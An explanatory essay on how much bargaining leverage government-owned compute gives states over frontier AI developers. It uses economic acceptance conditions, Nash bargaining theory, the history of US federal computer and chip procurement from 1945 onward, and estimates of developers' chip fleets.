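# How much leverage public compute gives governments over frontier AI developers

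## What leverage means and how to measure it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train and run models. Private companies own most of it. Public compute usually means the part that a government owns, funds or subsidises and allocates to users. Examples are the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain and the supercomputers of the European Union's EuroHPC programme. Universities, start-ups and public bodies apply for time on these machines, and officials decide who gets it.

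A government that decides who gets to use public compute can ask for something in return. It might want a developer to let a state institute test a new model before release, or to meet a certain security standard for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it). The most important companies to influence are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether a government can use public compute to influence them depends on how much they would give up for access.

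### An offer that the developer may refuse

A conditional compute offer is an offer of chip time in exchange for commitments. Regulation, by contrast, is mandatory. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies could not avoid these requirements by giving up a benefit. A developer that turns down a compute offer is no worse off than before the offer, and some developers are already in a strong position without it.

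In economics, a party's outside option is the best it can get by refusing a deal. The participation constraint is the requirement that accepting the deal with its conditions be at least as good as refusing. Leverage here means the largest cost a developer would bear to keep or gain what the government offers. It is measured in money and can be small even when the government owns many chips and the developer needs many.

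### The acceptance condition

Suppose the state offers *q* usable chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) at a price of *g* each, while the market price is *m*. The conditions cost the developer *C*, whether in lost revenue, staff time or disclosed secrets. If the developer can buy as many hours as it likes at the market price, refusing means paying *qm* for the same hours elsewhere. Accepting means paying *qg* and bearing *C*. The work that the hours make possible is the same either way and cancels out, so the developer accepts when

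*q*(*m* − *g*) ≥ *C*.

The left-hand side is the state's leverage, and it doesn't depend on the value of the work. Even if the hours produced the best model in the world, the state could extract no more than the discount, because the developer would have trained that model anyway. A state that charges the market price therefore has no leverage. With an open market, an offer of compute is worth the same as a cash grant equal to the discount.

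The sum changes when the developer cannot buy more. Refusing now means going without, and the relevant quantity is *v*, the marginal value of compute: what one more chip-hour is worth to the developer. The developer accepts when

*q*(*v* − *g*) ≥ *C*.

For a developer caught in a shortage, *v* exceeds *m*, because a company that valued an hour at less than its price would not be trying to buy it. (For a large block of hours, *v* should be the average over the block, because the developer does its most urgent work first and later hours are worth less.) *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders of chips. In such a market, a state could charge the full market price and still have leverage of *q*(*v* − *m*), because it had chips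 to rent. If the developer can buy the hours elsewhere but only later, its outside option is delayed compute, and the state's leverage comes from what the developer would lose by waiting.

If the state cuts off a developer that already depends on a public machine, the developer loses the discount and must also move its data and code and find replacement chips at short notice. These switching costs add to the state's leverage, so the state may have more power to renew conditions than it had to impose them. Its leverage is lowest after it has delivered the last hour of computing time.

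All of this concerns usable hours, and a headline allocation may contain far fewer of them than its size suggests. One reason is that a public supercomputer serves many users in turn. A developer that needs five thousand chips together for six weeks gets little from the same number of hours scattered between other people's jobs. Hours that arrive after a rival has released its model are also worth less than hours today. If the developer wrote its code for other chips, the machine does less useful work per hour until engineers have adapted and tested the code. Sastry and colleagues similarly observe that extra compute is useful only to people with the skill to exploit it.

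Weak security can do more damage than either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists protecting weights, algorithms and training data from theft among the basic functions of a compute provider. A developer that does not trust a shared public facility to prevent theft will keep its best model off it, and *q* for that model is then zero no matter how many hours of compute the state can offer.

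### Ten million chip-hours

In an invented example, the state offers ten million free chip-hours when the market price is $3 per chip-hour, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, so the offer is worth $30 million. The hours would keep about 1,140 chips busy for a year, or a cluster of 20,000 chips busy for three weeks. Amazon's cloud business had recently announced a cluster of that size when Sastry and colleagues wrote. In return, the recipient must hold back any model it trains with the hours for two weeks after completion, so that a state institute can test it.

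A university readily accepts. Delaying a paper by two weeks might cost it $20,000 in idle staff time, with perhaps a small risk that another group publishes first. The compute is worth less to the university than its $30 million market price, since it would never have bought ten million hours at that price. But even if it valued each hour at ten cents, the offer would be worth $1 million to it, fifty times the cost of the condition.

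A firm whose new model will earn $50 million a week would lose $100 million from a two-week delay. It would refuse the state's offer, because it can rent the same hours for $30 million. At that market price, the offer would cover a delay of about four days. For the firm to accept two weeks, the hours would have to be worth $100 million to it, or a *v* of $10 per chip-hour, more than three times the market price. The threshold is higher if some of the hours are unusable. If four-tenths of the ten million hours come too late and the rest run at half speed, only three million are usable. The table shows the value of a chip-hour at which the firm would accept, for different delays and amounts of usable time.

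| Usable chip-hours | 3-day delay | 1-week delay | 2-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2.10 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 5 million | $4.30 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 3 million | $7.10 | $16.70 | $33.30 |

Only the top left figure is below $3, so while the firm could still rent chips freely, it would accept only a fully usable allocation with a three-day delay.

The $100 million estimate may be too high. Serving a model costs money, so lost profit is smaller than lost revenue. The firm also still earns revenue from its previous model, and some customers will buy two weeks later. If these considerations reduce the loss to $60 million, the threshold for two weeks falls from $10 to $6. But a rival's release during those two weeks could take customers away permanently, in which case $100 million is too low. The firm can judge which is true much better than the ministry can.

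*C* also includes only what the conditions add to what the developer would have done anyway. A company that already gives outside testers two weeks with each model loses nothing by promising the state the same, so it will gladly accept the compute hours. Its signature is not evidence of leverage, although a written promise may have some value later if the company is tempted to stop giving testers that time.

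### Which models the conditions cover

So far the condition has applied to whatever the recipient trains on the public machine. The firm can therefore avoid having its main model tested by sending the state only minor work. Suppose it moves a batch of experiments and small models to the public machine, and holding these back for two weeks costs $200,000. It accepts at once, since it saves up to $30 million, and releases its main model on schedule without the test. The state has even helped the main model along, because moving the minor work frees up the firm's own chips.

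The state could instead demand that the condition cover every model the firm releases, wherever it trained them. This closes the gap but raises the firm's cost of complying. If the firm has four major releases a year, each worth $50 million a week, delaying all of them by two weeks costs it $400 million. For ten million free hours to be worth that much, *v* would have to be $40. The firm is therefore much more likely to refuse, which would leave the state with no condition on any model.

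As a compromise, the conditions might extend to later models that the firm builds from one it trained on the public machine, or to all models above some threshold of training compute. Each widening of the scope raises *C* and, for a fixed *q*, moves the firm closer to refusal. A regulator does not face this trade-off in the same form, because a law can impose the wider scope, whereas a state making an offer has to give the firm more in return for it. Heim and colleagues, for example, would give compute providers legal duties to keep records and verify what their customers do, and they insist that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its computing as internal.

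Narrow conditions and firm-wide ones thus fail in different ways, and neither would much deter a university or a small company with no lucrative model to delay. A conditional offer would probably attract mainly users like these, which economists call adverse selection.

### Bargaining and outside options

The acceptance condition gives the harshest terms a developer would take. The terms the two sides reach may be milder, because they will bargain over which mutually beneficial deal to choose. The standard account of such bargaining goes back to John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured against having no deal.

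In a simple example, a firm has a project that needs exactly ten million chip-hours and is worth $100 million to it, and only the state can supply them. The machine already exists, so the hours cost the state nothing extra. For simplicity, the example also assumes, unrealistically, that every dollar the conditions cost the firm is worth a dollar to the state. Conditions costing $30 million would leave the firm with a gain of $70 million and the state with $30 million, and the product of the two gains, in millions, would be 2,100. Conditions costing $50 million would give each side $50 million and the largest possible product, 2,500, so Nash's solution is an even split.

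Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled the haggling itself to explain why real bargainers might reach Nash's solution. The parties take turns making offers, and they have a reason to settle either because delay leaves them worse off or because the talks might break down. As this pressure to settle becomes very slight, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

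Now suppose the firm has access to a market at $3 per hour, so it can do the project without the state and keep $70 million. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain the outside-option principle in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey that draws on the 1986 paper. An outside option affects the bargain only if it is worth more to its holder than the bargain would otherwise have given. The holder then gets exactly the value of the option, and the other side keeps the rest. If both parties have options that good, they make no deal. Under this principle, it is a mistake to treat the $70 million as the firm's position without a deal and split the remaining $30 million, which would give the firm $85 million and the state $15 million.

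In the example, the firm's option is worth $70 million, more than the $50 million it would get from an even split. The state must therefore leave it $70 million and can impose conditions costing $30 million, the same figure the acceptance condition gives. At a market price of $6 an hour, the firm could keep only $40 million by going elsewhere. This is less than $50 million, so the even split applies and the conditions cost $50 million, although the firm would have accepted up to $60 million before walking away. In this example, a rise in the market price helps the state only until the price reaches $5 an hour, because above that the even split sets the limit.

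A threat to leave gives a party leverage only if the other side believes it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with a woman selling a house that she values at £50,000 to a man who values it at £70,000. They would normally agree on £60,000. A firm offer of £59,000 from somebody else does not raise the price, because the buyer knows that she would rather sell to him for £60,000 than accept it. If the other offer is £65,000, he has to match it.

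*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) provides some support for the principle. It compared the principle with the conventional method of splitting whatever exceeds the outside options, and found that the principle predicted well by comparison. However, a laboratory game is quite different from bargaining between a ministry and an AI company. The theory's predictions also depend on the rules of the game. In the basic model, a party must hear an offer from the other side before it can leave. If it can leave straight after the other side rejects its own offer, more than one outcome is possible.

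*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) is relevant to developers that can play two governments against each other. It analyses a seller who can trade with one of two buyers, one who values the good at *h* and another who values it at a lower figure, *l*. The outside option principle implies a price of *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is greater. If two states value a developer's cooperation at $100 million and $40 million, the principle implies a price of $50 million, and the second state's interest makes no difference. Yet the paper shows that when the players are very patient, any price between *h*/2 and *h* can arise in equilibrium, and costly delay is possible, unless further assumptions are made about how the players behave after a failed negotiation. A developer that two states want to work with may therefore do considerably better than the principle implies.

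The more patient side also gets more in these models, and Muthoo adds that a party is stronger if it is comfortable while the talks drag on, as the seller is while she still lives in her house. A frontier developer that can keep training on its own large fleet of chips throughout a negotiation is in a much stronger position than one that has promised investors a model by the spring and lacks the chips to train it. But this comfort affects the terms only when the outside options are poor, because a good enough alternative determines the terms instead.

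The state has outside options too, and they determine whether its threat to withhold compute is believable. If researchers are waiting for the machine, the state loses little by giving them the developer's share, so the developer has reason to believe the threat. A state with an idle machine resembles the corrupt policeman in another of Muthoo's examples, who catches a thief with a million dollars and threatens to report him unless he hands over nearly all of it. The policeman gains nothing by reporting him, so the thief can ignore the threat. On Muthoo's assumptions, they split the money evenly, however severe the legal penalty the thief would face.

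The state may also depend on the developer. Ministries and armed forces use commercial models, and if replacing one would cost a government $80 million, it cannot safely threaten to withdraw $30 million worth of compute from the company that supplies it, because the company might withdraw the model in response. The company would then lose the government's business, so its threat needs the same scrutiny as the government's. Still, each side has leverage over the other, and counting the state's chips measures only the state's. The state would regain much of its leverage if another developer offered a good substitute.

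A state can strengthen its bargaining position by making it harder for itself to concede. A minister can waive a condition by letter, but removing a condition from a statute requires a vote, so a developer has less reason to hold out against it. Muthoo finds that such partial commitments raise bargaining power when they are hard to revoke. They also raise the risk of stalemate if the developer has committed itself to an incompatible demand, for instance by telling its shareholders that no government will ever delay a release.

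The hardest quantities to measure are *v* and *C*, because the developer knows them and the state does not. The developer also has an incentive to claim that it has plenty of chips and that the conditions would be ruinous. Unequal information can cause bargaining to fail even when a deal would have benefited both sides. Officials can get better evidence from how much developers pay above the going rate for early delivery, how long they commit themselves in order to secure capacity, and whether they apply for public machines at all.

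### Control of a chip and control of a developer

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors including several OpenAI employees, make the best-known case for compute as an instrument of AI policy. They start with its importance to frontier models, noting that the amount used to train notable systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their speed. A fourth property, which supports the other three, is that a handful of firms dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the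 most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

The argument is persuasive about compute in general, but applying it to the owner of a public supercomputer requires a further premise, that whoever excludes the developer is its only supplier. Excludability means that the party holding a chip can deny others the use of that chip. The owner of a public machine can bar a developer from that machine, which costs the developer *q*(*m* − *g*) if it can rent the same hours elsewhere. Export controls come much closer to satisfying the premise because they act on the narrow part of the supply chain through which nearly all advanced chips pass, whereas a public supercomputer is one of many places where chips are used.

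Sastry and colleagues do not claim that subsidised compute would discipline the largest companies. They discuss it mainly as a way to help universities, non-profit groups and poorer countries, and to speed up beneficial or defensive uses of AI. Their description of the market in 2024 suggests that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three dominant cloud companies outside China, held the power to exclude developers, since most major developers of large models were their subsidiaries or partners. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers cut off customers who break the rules, but they say this depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work would otherwise migrate to places with less oversight. If a legal duty on every provider in one country is not enough to stop developers from finding compute elsewhere, a single public provider is unlikely to do so.

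The other two properties only partly help a bargaining state. It can measure exactly how many hours a developer has used on the public machine, and cut off access if the developer breaks its word about the work done there. Conditions that cover the whole firm are harder to check. Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and that learning this would require monitoring and reports from the owner. The state would have to secure that information as part of the bargain and offer something in return.

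A severe shortage makes the missing premise roughly true for a while. If every private supplier has sold out, only the state has hours to offer, and *v* replaces *m* in the acceptance condition. A government could also try to create a similar situation deliberately. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) mentions that a government or an alliance might acquire a large reserve of compute and use it to adjust the amount available in the economy, with the aim of influencing the pace of AI progress. A reserve that large would also take chips off the market that developers turn to when they refuse a public offer, which would worsen their outside option.

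## When the US government was the main buyer of computers, 1945–1975

For about fifteen years after the Second World War, the federal government was the only customer that mattered to most American computer makers. Few people expected ordinary businesses to want computers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the government provided roughly three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960. These firms sold machines to the government, whereas an AI developer would rent time on the government's machines, but in both cases the government can demand less when the firm has better alternatives. By the late 1970s the government was one customer among many, and some chip makers were refusing its terms.

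### Firing tables and codebreaking

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built it at the University of Pennsylvania. It had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $800,000. Kenneth Flamm's *Military Roots*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Creating the Computer*, describes fierce opposition from the scientists who ran wartime research, who thought electronic parts were too unreliable, but the Army took the risk. ENIAC's first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

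Codebreaking was the other early use. Britain was using its Colossus machines to read German army traffic two years before ENIAC ran. The US Navy took over an electronics laboratory at National Cash Register (NCR), an office equipment maker in Ohio. The laboratory grew from 20 people to 1,100 and built about 1,200 codebreaking machines. When the war ended, the Navy asked NCR to keep supplying it, but NCR refused because it wanted to return to its profitable office equipment business.

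The Navy then backed a group of its own wartime codebreakers who wanted to start a company. Seventeen established companies declined to invest before the group found a backer with Navy connections. The Navy bent its rules to give the new firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), contracts without competition. In 1947 the Navy ordered a general-purpose computer, Atlas, which ERA delivered in 1950. A year later ERA received permission to sell a commercial version. ERA had little reason to object to the Navy's control, since it existed to do Navy work. By one estimate in *Military Roots*, ERA accounted for 80 percent of the dollar value of computers sold in the United States through 1952.

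The Navy was a customer of both NCR and ERA and needed the same thing from each. Although it dominated the market for codebreaking machinery, it had no leverage over NCR, which had another business to return to and didn't need the work.

The armed services also used their money to spread technical knowledge. The Army and Navy helped to fund the mathematician John von Neumann's computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the contracts named five other centres that would receive working drawings and build copies. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, attributes this openness to the military's belief that it would need a large industry and research base to exploit computers. The institute had no product to protect, so it presumably lost little by agreeing. But Eckert and Mauchly hoped to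 sell computers, and when their university pressed them to sign over the patent rights to ENIAC's successor, they resigned and founded a company. Army patent lawyers later ruled that the main ideas were in the public domain, because too much time had passed since a report on the design had circulated.

### What IBM gained from SAGE

IBM hesitated to make computers because its managers saw no commercial market for them and its accounting machines were very profitable. The Korean War changed its plans. After IBM staff surveyed what government agencies needed, Thomas Watson Jr. persuaded his father, who ran the company, that there was demand for twenty machines. IBM paid to develop the resulting computer, the 701, in anticipation of those orders and had built nineteen by 1954. Federal orders also influenced the decision to produce a smaller business machine, the 650. Mowery reports that IBM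 forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the government. It eventually sold 1,800, of which the 50 expected federal orders would have been less than 3 percent.

A much larger contract came from the Air Force. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a computer network that collected radar reports and showed operators where aircraft were, so they could direct the defence against Soviet bombers. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned more than $500 million in revenue, according to the National Research Council. By comparison, all nineteen 701s, rented at $20,000 a month each, would have brought in only about $4.6 million a year.

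Between 7,000 and 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE at its peak, and they learned to build large, reliable machines that responded to events as they happened. IBM drew on this experience for SABRE, the airline reservation system it developed with American Airlines. SAGE also gave IBM early experience with magnetic-core memory, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed for Whirlwind, the computer from which SAGE grew. Magnetic-core memory remained the dominant kind of computer memory until 1973.

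In return, IBM accepted much outside control. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had set up at the Air Force's request, oversaw the system. Each centre had to have two computers, one running and one on standby. IBM shared the project with Burroughs, Western Electric and others. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the Air Force, took on most of the software. MIT licensed core memory to IBM's competitors as well, including Univac, RCA and General Electric, and collected $25 million in royalties on sales outside the government.

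RAND's programming division became a separate non-profit company. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, 6,000 of whom had moved to other businesses. Its policy was to let other employers recruit its staff and not to match their salary offers.

IBM could accept these terms because the contract paid for skills that it could sell elsewhere. The contract was only one source of IBM's later dominance. Mowery points out that IBM already had unusual strengths in marketing and manufacturing from its long history in office equipment. A firm without those strengths might have earned the same money from SAGE but gained less from the experience.

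### Stretch and LARC

The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories needed more calculation than any existing computer could provide. In 1955 its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, commissioned Remington Rand to design and build LARC, the Livermore Automatic Research Computer. The bidding terms required transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and the National Research Council judges that this specification alone advanced the state of the art. IBM began Stretch, a supercomputer for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1956 and installed it in 1961. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had funded IBM's work on memories and supercomputer designs.

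IBM built seven more Stretch machines, and half of those it sold went to nuclear weapons work. A few laboratories made up a large part of the market for such machines, so they could insist on components and performance that an ordinary business customer could not. Manufacturers could also expect the laboratories to buy the next generation. The commission later specified and bought the Control Data 6600 and the STAR 100. It also bought the Cray 1, whose development it had not funded.

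### Integrated circuits and the second-source rule

An integrated circuit combines many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an early version in 1958, with the company's money. The military paid for little of this research, but according to Mowery, the prospect of large military orders worked much like a prize. Private buyers were doubtful, and IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, chose not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile soon afterwards.

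According to *Anteing Up*, a RAND study of the chip industry (Slomovic, 1988), these orders were so valuable because the government paid high prices for early units and made progress payments, which gave firms cash before they delivered. Military users also told manufacturers in detail how the chips performed. In the middle and late 1950s, the services were already paying about twice as much as private customers for each semiconductor device.

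The military required each supplier to find a "second source", another American manufacturer able to make an identical part, so that a weapon would not depend on one factory. To comply, firms exchanged designs and taught each other enough about their production processes for the parts to match. A company would normally keep such knowledge from competitors, but when almost every customer was a government agency or one of its contractors, a firm that refused would have had almost nobody to sell to.

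Antitrust enforcement, as well as procurement, helped technology spread so widely. The Justice Department had sued AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, and IBM. The 1956 settlements required both companies to license patents cheaply, so some of the sharing in this period is weak evidence of the state's leverage as a customer.

The armed forces had similar success with a programming language. The Defense Department required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a common language for business programs, and required its own business programs to be written in it. Defence was such a large part of the market for custom software that these rules helped COBOL spread into commercial use.

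### The decline in numbers

Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, a later paper that updates his histories, traces the federal share of research and development by computer hardware firms. The table sets his figures beside the government's share of integrated-circuit purchases, which comes from Slomovic for the 1960s and from Mowery for later years. Slomovic and Mowery give different figures for 1965, and the table includes both.

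| Period | Federal share of computer makers' research spending | Government share of integrated-circuit purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | about 60% | not yet on sale |
| 1962 | – | 100% |
| Mid-1960s | about a third | 55% or 72% (1965) |
| 1968 | – | 37% |
| Mid-1970s | 22% (1975) | 20% (1974) |
| Around 1980 | 13% (1980) | 10% (1978) |
| 1990 | 6% | below 10% (military only) |
| 1997 | 0.4% | – |

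Federal contracts supported more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still about 35 percent in 1963. Purchases of whole computers shifted to private customers earlier. By 1966, federal installations made up no more than a tenth of the computers in use in the country, according to an estimate by Flamm that Mowery cites.

For semiconductors of all kinds, the government's share was 38 percent in 1955, peaked at 48 percent in 1960 and was 12 percent in 1977. These shares fell even as the government spent more. Its purchases of integrated circuits grew from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, while other customers' purchases grew from almost nothing to $197 million.

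### Why firms stopped accepting the terms

Federal orders for chips were growing, but chip makers could earn more than before by using the same engineers and production lines for commercial work. Suppose a firm has one design team free for a year, and a military contract would earn it $5 million before the cost of any special conditions. If the best commercial project would earn $1 million, the firm will accept conditions that cost it up to $4 million. If the best commercial project would instead earn $8 million, the firm will refuse the same contract even with no conditions attached.

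A firm with enough staff and factories could serve both markets, and many did. But military work became harder to combine with commercial work, for several reasons that Slomovic lists. Military chips had to survive a wider range of temperatures and radiation and go through a strict reliability programme. The manufacturer also had to keep supplying the same chip for the whole life of a weapon, long after commercial customers had moved on to better ones.

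The second-source rule would also have become riskier for a firm with commercial ambitions. While two manufacturers sold mainly to the military, a firm that taught its rival to make a part risked mainly military sales. By 1978, commercial customers bought nine-tenths of all integrated circuits, so teaching a rival could help it compete in a market much larger than the military one.

Government purchases helped create the commercial market that later reduced the government's influence over its suppliers. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of the number of semiconductor devices ever made cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent. Early military orders increased output, which lowered costs until ordinary industry could afford chips. A buyer that pays for a supplier to learn, without limiting where the supplier may use what it learns, should expect to lose leverage if the product has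 civilian uses.

Software went through a similar change. The Defense Department introduced another language, Ada, in 1984 and intended it for all defence applications. It hoped that commercial developers would adopt Ada too, as they had adopted COBOL, but they mostly ignored it. This was partly because the military's share of the market had shrunk, and partly because the large amount of existing defence software made the switch difficult.

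### VHSIC and the turn to commercial products

By the 1970s military chips were often technically behind commercial ones. The Pentagon tried to close the gap with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme and selected its first contractors in 1980. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million, or about $90 million a year. That was only about 4 percent of American integrated circuit sales in 1978, before the programme began, which were $2.08 billion.

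The Pentagon preferred to give VHSIC contracts to makers of defence systems because it thought they would be more likely to use the new chips, though it encouraged them to work with commercial chip makers. It required contractors to meet twice a year to report their progress and problems. It also restricted commercial use of the chips and their manufacturing methods because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. Contractors objected to the restrictions, having invested about $300 million of their own money, probably in the hope of commercial sales. IBM combined its VHSIC work with technology it already owned, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

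Slomovic reports that several commercial manufacturers did not bid because the chips were too specialised and security rules might limit what they could sell. Intel refused from the start. By 1988 it was preparing the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors and features one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, smaller than the 1.25 microns of the first VHSIC chips. The programme attracted companies with defence business but failed to attract Intel, one of the most capable commercial firms. A conditional offer of compute might similarly fail to attract a frontier developer.

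Mowery concludes that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government still had in a commercial chip market. Flamm also thinks the Pentagon had little to show for the money. The engineering results were better than these verdicts suggest. All six contractors in the first phase delivered working systems, though most were some months late, and in 1988 IBM announced a working chip from the next phase, which required half-micron features. But only one aircraft, the F-111D, was then receiving equipment with the new chips. Contractors blamed weapons managers for avoiding untried and expensive parts. The Pentagon was having trouble getting its own programmes, as well as the industry, to adopt the technology.

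In 1987 the government tried a milder approach, paying half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. The original plan was for competitors to share sensitive manufacturing knowledge, as chip firms had done in the 1960s to win military orders. They never did so, despite the subsidy, and the consortium moved to joint work with their equipment suppliers.

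In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to specify what a product must do, not how to make it. They could use detailed military specifications only with a waiver and only when no practical alternative existed. The same year, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, telling agencies to prefer commercial products and exempting sellers of those products from many special requirements. Government orders were no longer attractive enough for sellers to accept the old conditions, so the government dropped many of those conditions to get better technology.

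### How far the parallel holds

Federal influence lasted longest where civilian customers were few. In 1972, when the government had long been a minor buyer of ordinary computers, it still bought more than 40 percent of machines in the highest performance class. By 1980 its share of that class had fallen to just over 13 percent, although its share of supercomputers alone remained higher. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the nuclear laboratories, used advance purchase agreements, prepayment and direct subsidies to get the machines it wanted.

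The government had more leverage as a large buyer of computers than it has today as a small supplier of compute. In the 1950s, a computer company that lost federal business could lose most of its revenue, and no other customer could make up the loss. A frontier developer that loses access to a public machine can look to private suppliers for chips. Government contracts for AI services restore some of that earlier leverage, but only to the extent that a developer depends on the revenue.

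The US government's early demands were also easier for suppliers to accept. It mostly specified the properties of machines it would use itself, and it could check them on delivery. A government that wants safety tests on a developer's main commercial models is asking for control over products the developer sells to other customers. The closest precedent is the VHSIC programme's limits on commercial use, which helped keep commercial firms away and which even the defence contractors tried to loosen.

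## How much compute governments and frontier developers have

Governments own far less AI compute than the companies they might want to influence. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. A government cannot offer more chip-hours than it has, so its total caps *q* in the acceptance condition.

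### Chips and dollars

Developers and governments use many kinds of chips, which differ in speed, so analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, explains its method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides the number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in AI) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

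The unit uses the manufacturer's specified maximum speed, which chips rarely reach in practice, and ignores differences in memory and networking. These errors would matter in a close comparison, such as between OpenAI and Google, but they matter less here because public and private fleets often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The calculations below convert fleet sizes to dollars using a rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour. At that price, an H100 running nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) provides about $24,000 worth of compute. Large customers on long contracts may pay much less.

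### The developers' fleets

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The same power could run about 909,000 GB200s, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

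OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so it keeps older chips as it adds new ones. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of up to about six months for installation. It estimates OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is uncertain partly because the 1.9 gigawatts may cover cooling and power conversion as well as computing equipment, in which case the fleet would be smaller.

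As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion and the likely price per chip-hour. This estimate was 1.64 million, with a wider interval. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement makes a large error less likely.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a rival and so not a neutral source, wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, allowing for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assuming that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's latest. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, supports an estimate of this size, since it alone had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's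 reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which is low for a company with nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
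| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies do not disclose how they divide chips between frontier AI and uses such as advertising or cloud rental. The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold worldwide at the time, of which perhaps 16 million were running. By these figures, the five developers used a little under 40% of the world's working AI compute.

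OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate may not cover every chip, but a developer that refused a public offer of compute would turn to these companies, and depending on them is a weakness. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that they could curtail its compute or change the price, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A public supplier that did not sell AI models might therefore appeal to developers, if it had enough chips to replace a meaningful part of what the hyperscalers provide.

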